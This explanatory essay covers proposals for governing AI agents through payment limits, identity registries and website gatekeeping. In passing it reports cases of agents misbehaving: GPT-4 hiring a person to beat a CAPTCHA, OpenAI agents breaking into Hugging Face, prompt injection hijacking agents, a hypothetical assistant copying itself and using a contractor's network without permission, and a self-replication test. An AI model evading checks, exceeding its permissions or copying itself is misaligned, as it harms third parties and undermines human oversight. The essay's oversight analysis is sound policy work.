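Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a framework for AI agents in January 2026. Under the framework, existing principles such as accountability still apply but need translating into practice. European Union rules on crypto-assets have given banks a legal basis for using stablecoins, according to the Clifford Chance notes, though they weren't written for agents.

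### Payments as a brake on agents

All of this mainly protects shoppers and banks. In *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a September 2025 post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Peter Denton proposed using payments to control the agents themselves. Denton works in payment operations at the bank, but the post doesn't represent its policy.

Denton finds that payments have the same four properties that Sastry and colleagues found in computing power. Payments come in exact amounts, a few banks and networks carry most of them, and those firms can see a payment and refuse it. Banks already use these powers to enforce sanctions and stop money laundering.

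Money also greatly extends what an agent can do. An agent with money could hire people, buy advertising or rent computing power to run copies of itself. Denton notes that in 2023 GPT-4 hired a worker through the website Taskrabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep machines out. A regulator could let agents have money and take it away if they caused harm, but it can't take back a model that someone has already published. Denton calls giving agents abilities that can be withdrawn "reversible unhobbling", borrowing a word for improvements that make a model more useful after training.

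The post lists five possible tools:

- compulsory registration of wallets that agents control;
- tighter management of the software connections through which agents reach financial services;
- limits on what agents may buy, how often they may pay and how much they may spend;
- systems that flag unusual payments and pass them to someone for review;
- powers, prepared in advance, to cut agents off in high-risk situations.

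People's own accounts would stay as they are. Denton suggests a central bank could hold the emergency powers where financial stability is at risk, and a consumer regulator could run the register.

The two groups are hard to tell apart. An agent using its principal's ordinary card can look like the principal, so the limits would apply mainly to registered agents. The limits would work best when an agent does something its principal doesn't want. Denton gives the example of a journalist whose OpenAI agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking for confirmation. A spending cap would also stop a malfunctioning agent from renting $40,000 of computing power overnight.

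A principal who intends the harm can pay from a personal account. In the earlier example of 3,000 false invoices, the agent pays only for its computing. The victims send money to the fraudster, so the bank would need to watch the fraudster's account, as money laundering rules already require.

### If agents turn to cryptocurrency

In an article based on a workshop with researchers, AI companies and regulators, Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) also consider limiting agents' access to payments. They worry that rogue agents, or agents working for malicious people, could build up wealth faster than regulators can react. Their suggestions include restricting the kinds of payment agents can make and setting up procedures for freezing accounts linked to rogue agents.

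But they warn that strict limits could push agents towards cryptocurrency payments, which are easy to start using, hard to reverse and poorly supervised. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) explains that software must pass checks designed for people and companies to open a bank account, but needs none to control a cryptocurrency wallet.

Denton had already replied to this objection. Most meaningful economic activity, such as hiring people and buying supplies, still involves the regulated financial system. An agent with cryptocurrency usually needs an exchange to turn it into ordinary money, so regulators can watch the exchanges. Denton also expects large exchanges and stablecoin issuers to become control points. There is some sign of this in reports from June 2026, cited by GLEIF, that Visa, Mastercard and the payment company Stripe were building a joint stablecoin platform.

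The reply works well against a fraudster who wants to pay rent. It is weaker against an agent that needs only computing power and data, because such an agent may never need ordinary money. Systems like x402 are built to sell digital services for stablecoins. Denton's argument therefore depends on how many cloud companies will accept stablecoins from a customer they haven't identified. Freezing a single wallet won't help much either, since software can create millions of them in seconds.

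Hadfield and colleagues suggest that AI companies train their agents to refuse cryptocurrency unless a human has authorised it. This would be inexpensive and would cover most people who use commercial agents. But it wouldn't stop someone from retraining an open-weight model to accept cryptocurrency, and people who do that are the most likely to want an untraceable agent.

### What a filter would block

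Banks could also screen agent payments for signs of harm. Suppose agents make 10 million payments, of which 100 are harmful, and a filter catches 90% of the harmful ones while wrongly blocking 1% of the rest. It would block 90 harmful payments and about 100,000 lawful ones, or roughly 1,100 lawful payments for each harmful one.

Real fraud filters could do worse at first. Participants at the Clifford Chance meeting pointed out that fraud systems treat automated behaviour as suspicious, even though lawful agents also behave this way. They knew of no satisfactory solution.

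One improvement is to screen only large payments. If 2% of the lawful payments and half of the harmful ones are over $500, the same filter would stop 45 harmful payments and block 2,000 lawful ones, or about 44 lawful payments for each harmful one. But a wrongdoer could split a large payment into small ones.

Another option is to ask the user to confirm a suspicious payment instead of refusing it. If each confirmation takes 20 seconds, the 100,000 false alarms would take users about 560 hours in total, which is a small amount of time across 10 million payments. Confirmation helps if the agent misunderstood its instructions or if someone has hijacked it, but not if the user is the wrongdoer.

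Payment controls may be most useful against hijacking. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or email that an agent reads. The same instructions can hijack thousands of agents at once, much as one bad setting can switch off thousands of solar inverters. But if 5,000 agents each send $60 to the same new shop within an hour, the pattern is easy to spot, and the shop's bank can hold the $300,000 while it investigates.

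### Harm that needs no payment

Agents can do harm without making payments, although Denton argues that agents without financial access can't act at a meaningful scale. OpenAI's agents didn't need to buy anything to break into Hugging Face, and the voice clone of President Biden needed only a phone company. An agent can also steal passwords, spread lies or harass someone without spending money, if its principal pays for the computing.

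A payment filter can't stop harmful uses that need no payment or that switch to stablecoins, so even an excellent filter has a limited effect. Suppose that 30 of every 100 harmful uses need the agent to make a payment, that the filter catches 90% of those, and that a third of the ones it catches switch to stablecoins. The filter prevents 18 harmful uses. Catching every harmful payment would raise that to only 20, because 10 uses would switch to stablecoins and the other 70 need no payment.

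## Identity and website access for AI agents

A harmful agent that never pays for anything still needs access to the websites it misuses. It has to reach a review site to post fake reviews, and it has to log in somewhere to use a stolen password. Website owners can admit or block the agent, but few sites can reliably tell that a visitor is an agent, let alone whose agent it is.

### Tools outside the model

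Developers usually try to make an agent safer by changing the agent, for example by training it to follow instructions. Alan Chan, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and co-authors instead listed systems outside the agent that could make it safer. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* they compare the two approaches to driver training and traffic lights. They sort the outside tools by what the tools do:

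| Function | Tool | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute actions | Identity binding | Links an agent to a person or company |
| | Certification | Confirms facts about an agent, such as which tools it can use |
| | Agent ID | Holds those facts for one running agent |
| Shape interactions | Agent channel | Gives agents their own route into a service, apart from human traffic |
| | Oversight layer | Lets a person step in and change what an agent does |
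| | Communication protocols | Help agents work together |
| | Commitment devices | Make agents keep their agreements |
| Detect and undo harm | Incident reporting | Lets people and other agents report problems |
| | Rollback | Reverses what an agent did |

Some of these tools are useful even if only one company adopts them, such as an oversight layer that a company puts on its own agents. But an agent ID is only useful once the websites the agent visits recognise it.

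Identity binding means verifying who the principal is, then linking that identity to the agent or its actions. The link doesn't have to be public. Chan and colleagues point out that people can strip identifying labels from a message, so a trusted intermediary might hold the identity and release it only when necessary.

### A traceable pseudonym

Investigators eventually traced the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face to OpenAI's agents, but they might not be able to trace a future attack by someone who hides their tracks. Hadfield and colleagues describe an identifier that participants in their August workshop designed for this purpose. It would work like this:

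1. An agent registers with a third-party registry, which records its principal.
2. The registry issues a pseudonym that the agent can show to websites. The pseudonym doesn't reveal who the principal is.
3. The registry also holds an "agent profile", which covers the models the agent uses, how they did in tests, which company provides the agent, what it may do and who approved that.
4. Each website decides how much to check. It can ignore identity, confirm that a pseudonym exists, or ask for parts of the profile.
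5. If the agent does harm, the registry can trace the pseudonym to the principal. A neutral third party could hold the sensitive records and release them only through a proper legal process.

The pseudonym works much like a car's number plate. The checks also get stricter as the risk rises, as they do for people. A person needs identification to open a bank account but not to buy a newspaper with cash. Similarly, an agent might need no identifier to read a news site but a full profile to rent AI chips.

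Hadfield and colleagues say the scheme needs no new law or government body, because companies could build it from existing and proposed standards. This would make it quick to start. But someone would have to pay for the registry, and a registry that charged for each agent would have a reason to accept weak proof of identity, as some phone companies do when they sign robocalls.

### Copies and merged agents

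A person has only one body, but anyone with the right files can copy an AI agent. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the problem with a story set in 2030, in which a man lets his AI assistant speed up his home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's AI and sends out a cluster of small, cheap agents to test his router. Three months later, two FBI agents come to his door because his network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The small AI agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the AI that approved the connection.

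Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity. "Thin" identity connects each action to a human principal. "Thick" identity separates one agent from another, so that the law can penalise the right one. They think thin identity won't be enough, because agents make many decisions that no human reviews, and penalising the principal can't always prevent those.

Even a minimal form of identity is hard to maintain when agents delegate to other agents. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) explain in *AI Identity* that each agent in a chain should receive no more authority than the one before it. OAuth 2.0, the common standard for delegated access on the web, handles one step well but can't verify a longer chain. Limiting each agent's authority also doesn't limit the total. If an agent may send 100 emails a day and makes 50 copies with the same permission, the copies can send 5,000 emails a day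 without any of them exceeding its authority. Someone has to keep a running count across the original agent and all its copies.

Many organisations can't yet tell their own agents apart. Otsuka and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.9% of organisations give agents identities of their own. Another 45.6% run them on shared access keys, so a key's activity log may not show which agent used it.

Arbel and colleagues propose a new type of company, the "A-corp", which humans would own and AIs would run. It could own property, sign contracts and be sued in its own name. It would provide thin identity because every official act would need the company's digital certificate, so a court could trace the act to the company and then to its registered owners.

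Their argument for thick identity is more speculative. AIs need money and computing power for almost any goal, and the A-corp would hold both. Its AI managers would share control only with AIs whose goals they trusted, because they could lose both by choosing badly. Badly run A-corps would run out of money, and the survivors would behave like single agents with stable goals. A fine would then reduce what the whole group could do, giving it a reason to obey the law.

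This avoids the question of how many AIs there are, because the law would only have to count companies. But a badly run A-corp could do a lot of harm before it went bankrupt, and an AI running on stolen computing power wouldn't need a company. Hadfield and colleagues also worry that people could escape liability by shifting it onto an agent with legal personhood. Lawmakers are already considering similar ideas. By late August 2026, Argentina's Congress had a bill from President Javier Milei, and Delaware had introduced a proposal for an "Artificial Intelligence Company".

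### Security firms as gatekeepers

Private firms already decide which agents can use many websites. Site owners hire security companies, such as Cloudflare and HUMAN Security, to keep out bots that copy content, post spam or overload servers. Hadfield and colleagues cite a July 2026 report from Cloudflare that more than half of internet traffic was no longer human and that requests from AI agents had risen by over 1,700%. Non-human traffic also includes search engine crawlers and other simple bots, and Cloudflare profits from worry about bots, so the report is only a rough guide to how much agents are doing.

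Older defences against bots look for suspicious behaviour or set puzzles that are hard for machines. In the blog post *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, Chan expects agents that can read images to make the puzzles even less effective. Security firms could respond by feeding agents misleading content or changing a page in ways that people don't notice.

Website operators want to let some agents in, especially ones that buy things. A security firm can keep a list of approved agents and have each one sign its requests, as phone companies sign calls. The signature can't show what the agent will do, since the same model can respond differently to the same input.

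These lists give the firms a lot of power. If one firm protects 20,000 websites and leaves a small developer's agent off its list, the agent may lose access to all of them, even though no website owner has decided to refuse it.

### Amazon's fight with shopping agents

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet, whose assistant can shop for its user. Amazon sued to keep the assistant out of its shop, alleging that it used customers' accounts without identifying itself as an AI and against Amazon's terms. On 9 March 2026 a federal court ordered Perplexity to stop while the case continued. The court thought Amazon was likely to win because Amazon hadn't authorised the access, even if its customers had.

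The Ninth Circuit appeals court cancelled that order on 4 August. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that the result depended on how the assistant works. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity. Perplexity's servers send back instructions for navigating the page, and the user's browser then contacts Amazon. American hacking law punishes a person who gains access to a computer without permission, and the judges held that the user was the one gaining access, with the assistant as a tool.

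The judges also considered Amazon's evidence of harm weak. They wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 10 September the court rejected a further request from Amazon and left its ruling in place.

The law firm Cooley's alert *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that the ruling covers only the hacking laws and isn't a final decision on the case. An AI company could still be liable if its agent had more autonomy or if its own servers contacted the website directly. This gives developers a reason to run agents through the user's computer, where websites will find it hardest to tell the agent from the user.

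Amazon then turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon started blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, on 20 September and filed an amended complaint against Perplexity the next day. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse can use stored details without seeing them. Amazon also argues that apps that buy things for customers should operate openly and respect a shop's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps should with restaurants.

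Amazon showed a pop-up to people who sent Muse to its site, saying that an unauthorised agent violated conditions they had agreed to. Amazon's contract is with those customers, and it is unlikely to want to sue them, though it could close their accounts. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself. It could evidently recognise Muse anyway, but a small shop probably couldn't.

### ByteDance's phone agent

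In China, the owners of the largest apps have kept an agent out of their apps without going to court. In December 2025, ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and the phone maker ZTE released a test phone with a built-in assistant called Doubao. Doubao reads the screen and taps the buttons, so it can order a milk tea through a delivery app not designed for agents.

A day later, according to 符 (2026), in *突发！豆包想操纵手机，被腾讯和阿里们集体“封杀”*, some people who had let Doubao operate WeChat, Tencent's messaging app, found that WeChat had logged them out. ByteDance withdrew the feature the following day. WeChat denied taking any special action and said its existing security controls might have been responsible. Two days after that, ByteDance also restricted what Doubao could do in finance apps and games.

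ByteDance asked app developers for permission when it released a consumer version in September 2026. Under its new protocol, developers can refuse Doubao access to a whole app, a single page or a particular action. Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao Phone* (2026) lists the apps that refused in the first 30 days, which ended on 14 October. Tencent accounted for 65 of the 151 and the online retailer Alibaba for 23. Several banks also refused, as did the AI apps DeepSeek and Kimi. 符 puts the total at 155.

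People can still install these apps and use them by hand, as 钛媒体's *被半个互联网拒绝，豆包手机有解吗？* explains, but the assistant won't operate them. ByteDance updates the list every week and plans to extend the assistant gradually to other apps. A developer that says nothing can therefore expect Doubao to operate its app eventually. A two-person company is more likely than Tencent to miss the notice.

### When the gatekeeper has its own agent

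Tencent and Alibaba gave no reasons for refusing, though they may have good ones. An agent that misreads a screen could send money to the wrong person, and it isn't clear who would be responsible. But both companies are building agents that compete with Doubao. Someone who asks Doubao for the best-value phone no longer starts by browsing Taobao, Alibaba's shopping app, and may never see the products Taobao recommends.

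In June 2026 WeChat began letting developers open their services to AI, with Meituan, KFC and others in the first test. Developers can either authorise an AI to call their services or write functions for it. This is probably safer than having an agent tap buttons, because the developer decides exactly what the agent can do. It also lets Tencent, WeChat's owner, decide which agents get access.

Amazon has its own shopping assistant. Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit that Amazon's ban was meant to stifle AI rivals, according to Law360's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026). Amazon cited security concerns, but the judges found them unconvincing on the evidence they had.

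The same conflict could affect security firms. Chan worries that a firm could secretly exempt some agents from its defences or give preferred agents faster access, especially if it also sells an agent. Outsiders would struggle to detect this, because a developer whose agent fails can't easily tell whether the firm blocked the agent or the agent has a bug.

Regulators could require a gatekeeper that sells its own agent to publish its access conditions and admit any agent that meets them. For example, Amazon might require a signature, no stored passwords and at most 60 page requests a minute. American utilities have a similar duty to connect small generators that compete with their own power stations. But Amazon's assistant can use Amazon's data without visiting any pages, so it would still have an advantage under equal access rules. Shops would also need some way to recover the cost of serving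 agents, which don't look at advertisements.

### Who should build it

Chan expects private firms to build most of this infrastructure without government help. People won't buy agents they can't control, and websites want agents that behave well, so firms have reason to make agents controllable and well behaved. Chan thinks only one task clearly requires government: letting other people verify official IDs, for example by publishing a digital key.

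Firms have less reason to prevent failures that spread across many companies, since customers rarely choose a product on that basis. For example, a prompt injection on a supplier's website could hijack the stock-ordering agents of every business that buys there. For such cases, Chan suggests shared monitoring and emergency "circuit breakers", like the ones that pause trading on stock exchanges. In other cases, governments should watch for problems and act if they find evidence of them. When Chan wrote, it wasn't clear whether gatekeepers would favour some agents over others. The disputes over Perplexity and Doubao are good reason to investigate, though they don't prove favouritism.

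Others want the law to require registration. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, would require every agent that does anything consequential to have a registered, legally responsible person behind it. As with companies and cars, registration wouldn't prevent all harm, but someone would be responsible for it. Arbel and colleagues also expect voluntary adoption to fall short.

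Blycha and colleagues mainly worry about delay. A registration rule covers less if many unregistered agents already exist when it begins. They cite an October 2026 study in which Anthropic tested whether models could copy themselves. An openly available model spread to every machine on an eight-machine network in four of five trials, though the researchers had made the machines trivial to break into. Registration wouldn't stop such copying, but providers could refuse to serve an unregistered copy, as in Cowen and Pearson's scheme.

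The proposed registry would also create a gatekeeper, because it would run on protocols from a company called Nooriam, which currently controls the specification and certifies software that follows it. A government that adopted the design would want an independent body to take over that role first.

Chan's argument is strongest where the person who wants to trace an agent can also refuse to deal with it. A hotel that loses money when agents make false bookings will demand identification even if no law requires it. The argument is much weaker for people harmed by an agent they never agreed to deal with. Someone harassed by an anonymous agent, for example, has no contract with its owner and no chance to check its credentials first. A registration law would help that person most if it applied to the services the agent depends on, such as email and social media.

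### Standards and laws in late 2026

As of November 2026, no country had a binding, general requirement to identify AI agents. The closest thing was probably the European Union's register for high-risk AI systems, which covers providers of systems for certain sensitive uses. Most agents fall outside it, and it includes no check on what a system does once it is running.

The United States is still developing standards for agent identity. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a concept paper on the subject, but Otsuka and colleagues found that it gave no guidance on implementation. In February 2026 the government also launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative. Congress hasn't passed a law on AI identity.

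Internet engineers have drafted a way to combine existing standards into a system for agents, but in April its security sections were unfinished. Otsuka and colleagues concluded that no single standard covered an agent's identity from its creation to its retirement. Proving which program is making a request is the most developed part, while tracing authority through a chain of agents is the least developed.

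Singapore's January 2026 framework for AI agents is guidance, not law. The country's cyber security agency had already listed identity spoofing, where an agent or attacker pretends to be someone else, among the threats to agents. Singapore has a digital identity system for businesses that records which employees may act for a company, and Blycha and colleagues think it could be extended to agents.

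Vietnam and Estonia may move sooner. A draft law that Vietnam's National Assembly received in October 2026 would give software electronic identities and let officials link each one to its owner or lawful manager. Estonia is testing identity codes for AI agents. No country had produced a working national system by November.

### Agents that pose as people

An identifier helps a website recognise an agent only if the agent shows it. An agent can instead log in with its principal's password and behave like a person, in which case the website will probably treat it as one.

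This limits what compulsory registration can do. Suppose 60 of every 100 harmful uses need a service that demands registration, and these services recognise half of the unregistered agents. They block 30 uses, and if a third of those later succeed with a better disguise, the rule prevents 20. If agents got better at imitating people and the services recognised only a fifth of them, the rule would prevent 8.

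A website that tries to catch agents posing as people has to question some of its human visitors too. Suppose it has 90,000 human visitors and 10,000 such agents a day. A filter that catches 80% of the agents and wrongly suspects 2% of the people would stop 8,000 agents and 1,800 people. The same people may be stopped every day, for instance because they use privacy software or a screen reader for the blind. Checking everyone would be fairer, but at ten seconds each it would take 250 hours of people's time a day. A check that required official ID would also exclude people who have none or won't show it to a shop.

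Many websites don't need to know whether a visitor is human. A hotel, for example, mainly needs to know that someone will pay for the room. Chan and colleagues suggest an identifier could reveal only that a real person is responsible for the agent, so honest users wouldn't have to pretend they were browsing the site themselves. Review sites and social networks are harder, because their users often want to know that a person wrote what they are reading. A person can lend their proof of identity to an agent, so these sites would also have to look for suspicious activity, such as one reviewer claiming to have stayed in forty hotels in a week.

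### What a registry would know

Tracing agents also means collecting information about the people who use them. Someone might have an agent look up symptoms, compare divorce lawyers and apply for jobs at a competitor. If each website saw the same identifier, the sites could combine their records. The workshop's pseudonyms are "pairwise", which normally means that each website sees a different one, so the sites can't link their records by comparing pseudonyms.

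The registry itself is a bigger risk. If websites query it about every visit, it will hold a record of where each person's agent goes, which a hacker or a government could obtain. Chan notes that people might avoid a government-built system for fear of surveillance or censorship, but a private registry would hold the same information.

One remedy is a signed credential that a website can check without contacting the registry. Blycha and colleagues point out that digital driving licences already work this way for people, but no national identity system yet offers an equivalent that an agent can carry from one organisation to another. The drawback is that cancelling a credential doesn't take effect immediately, because websites don't check with the registry. If a credential lasts 24 hours, a harmful agent could keep using it for up to a day after the registry cancels it. If it lasts five minutes,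 the agent has to renew it 288 times a day, but each renewal shows the registry only that the agent is running, not which websites it has visited.
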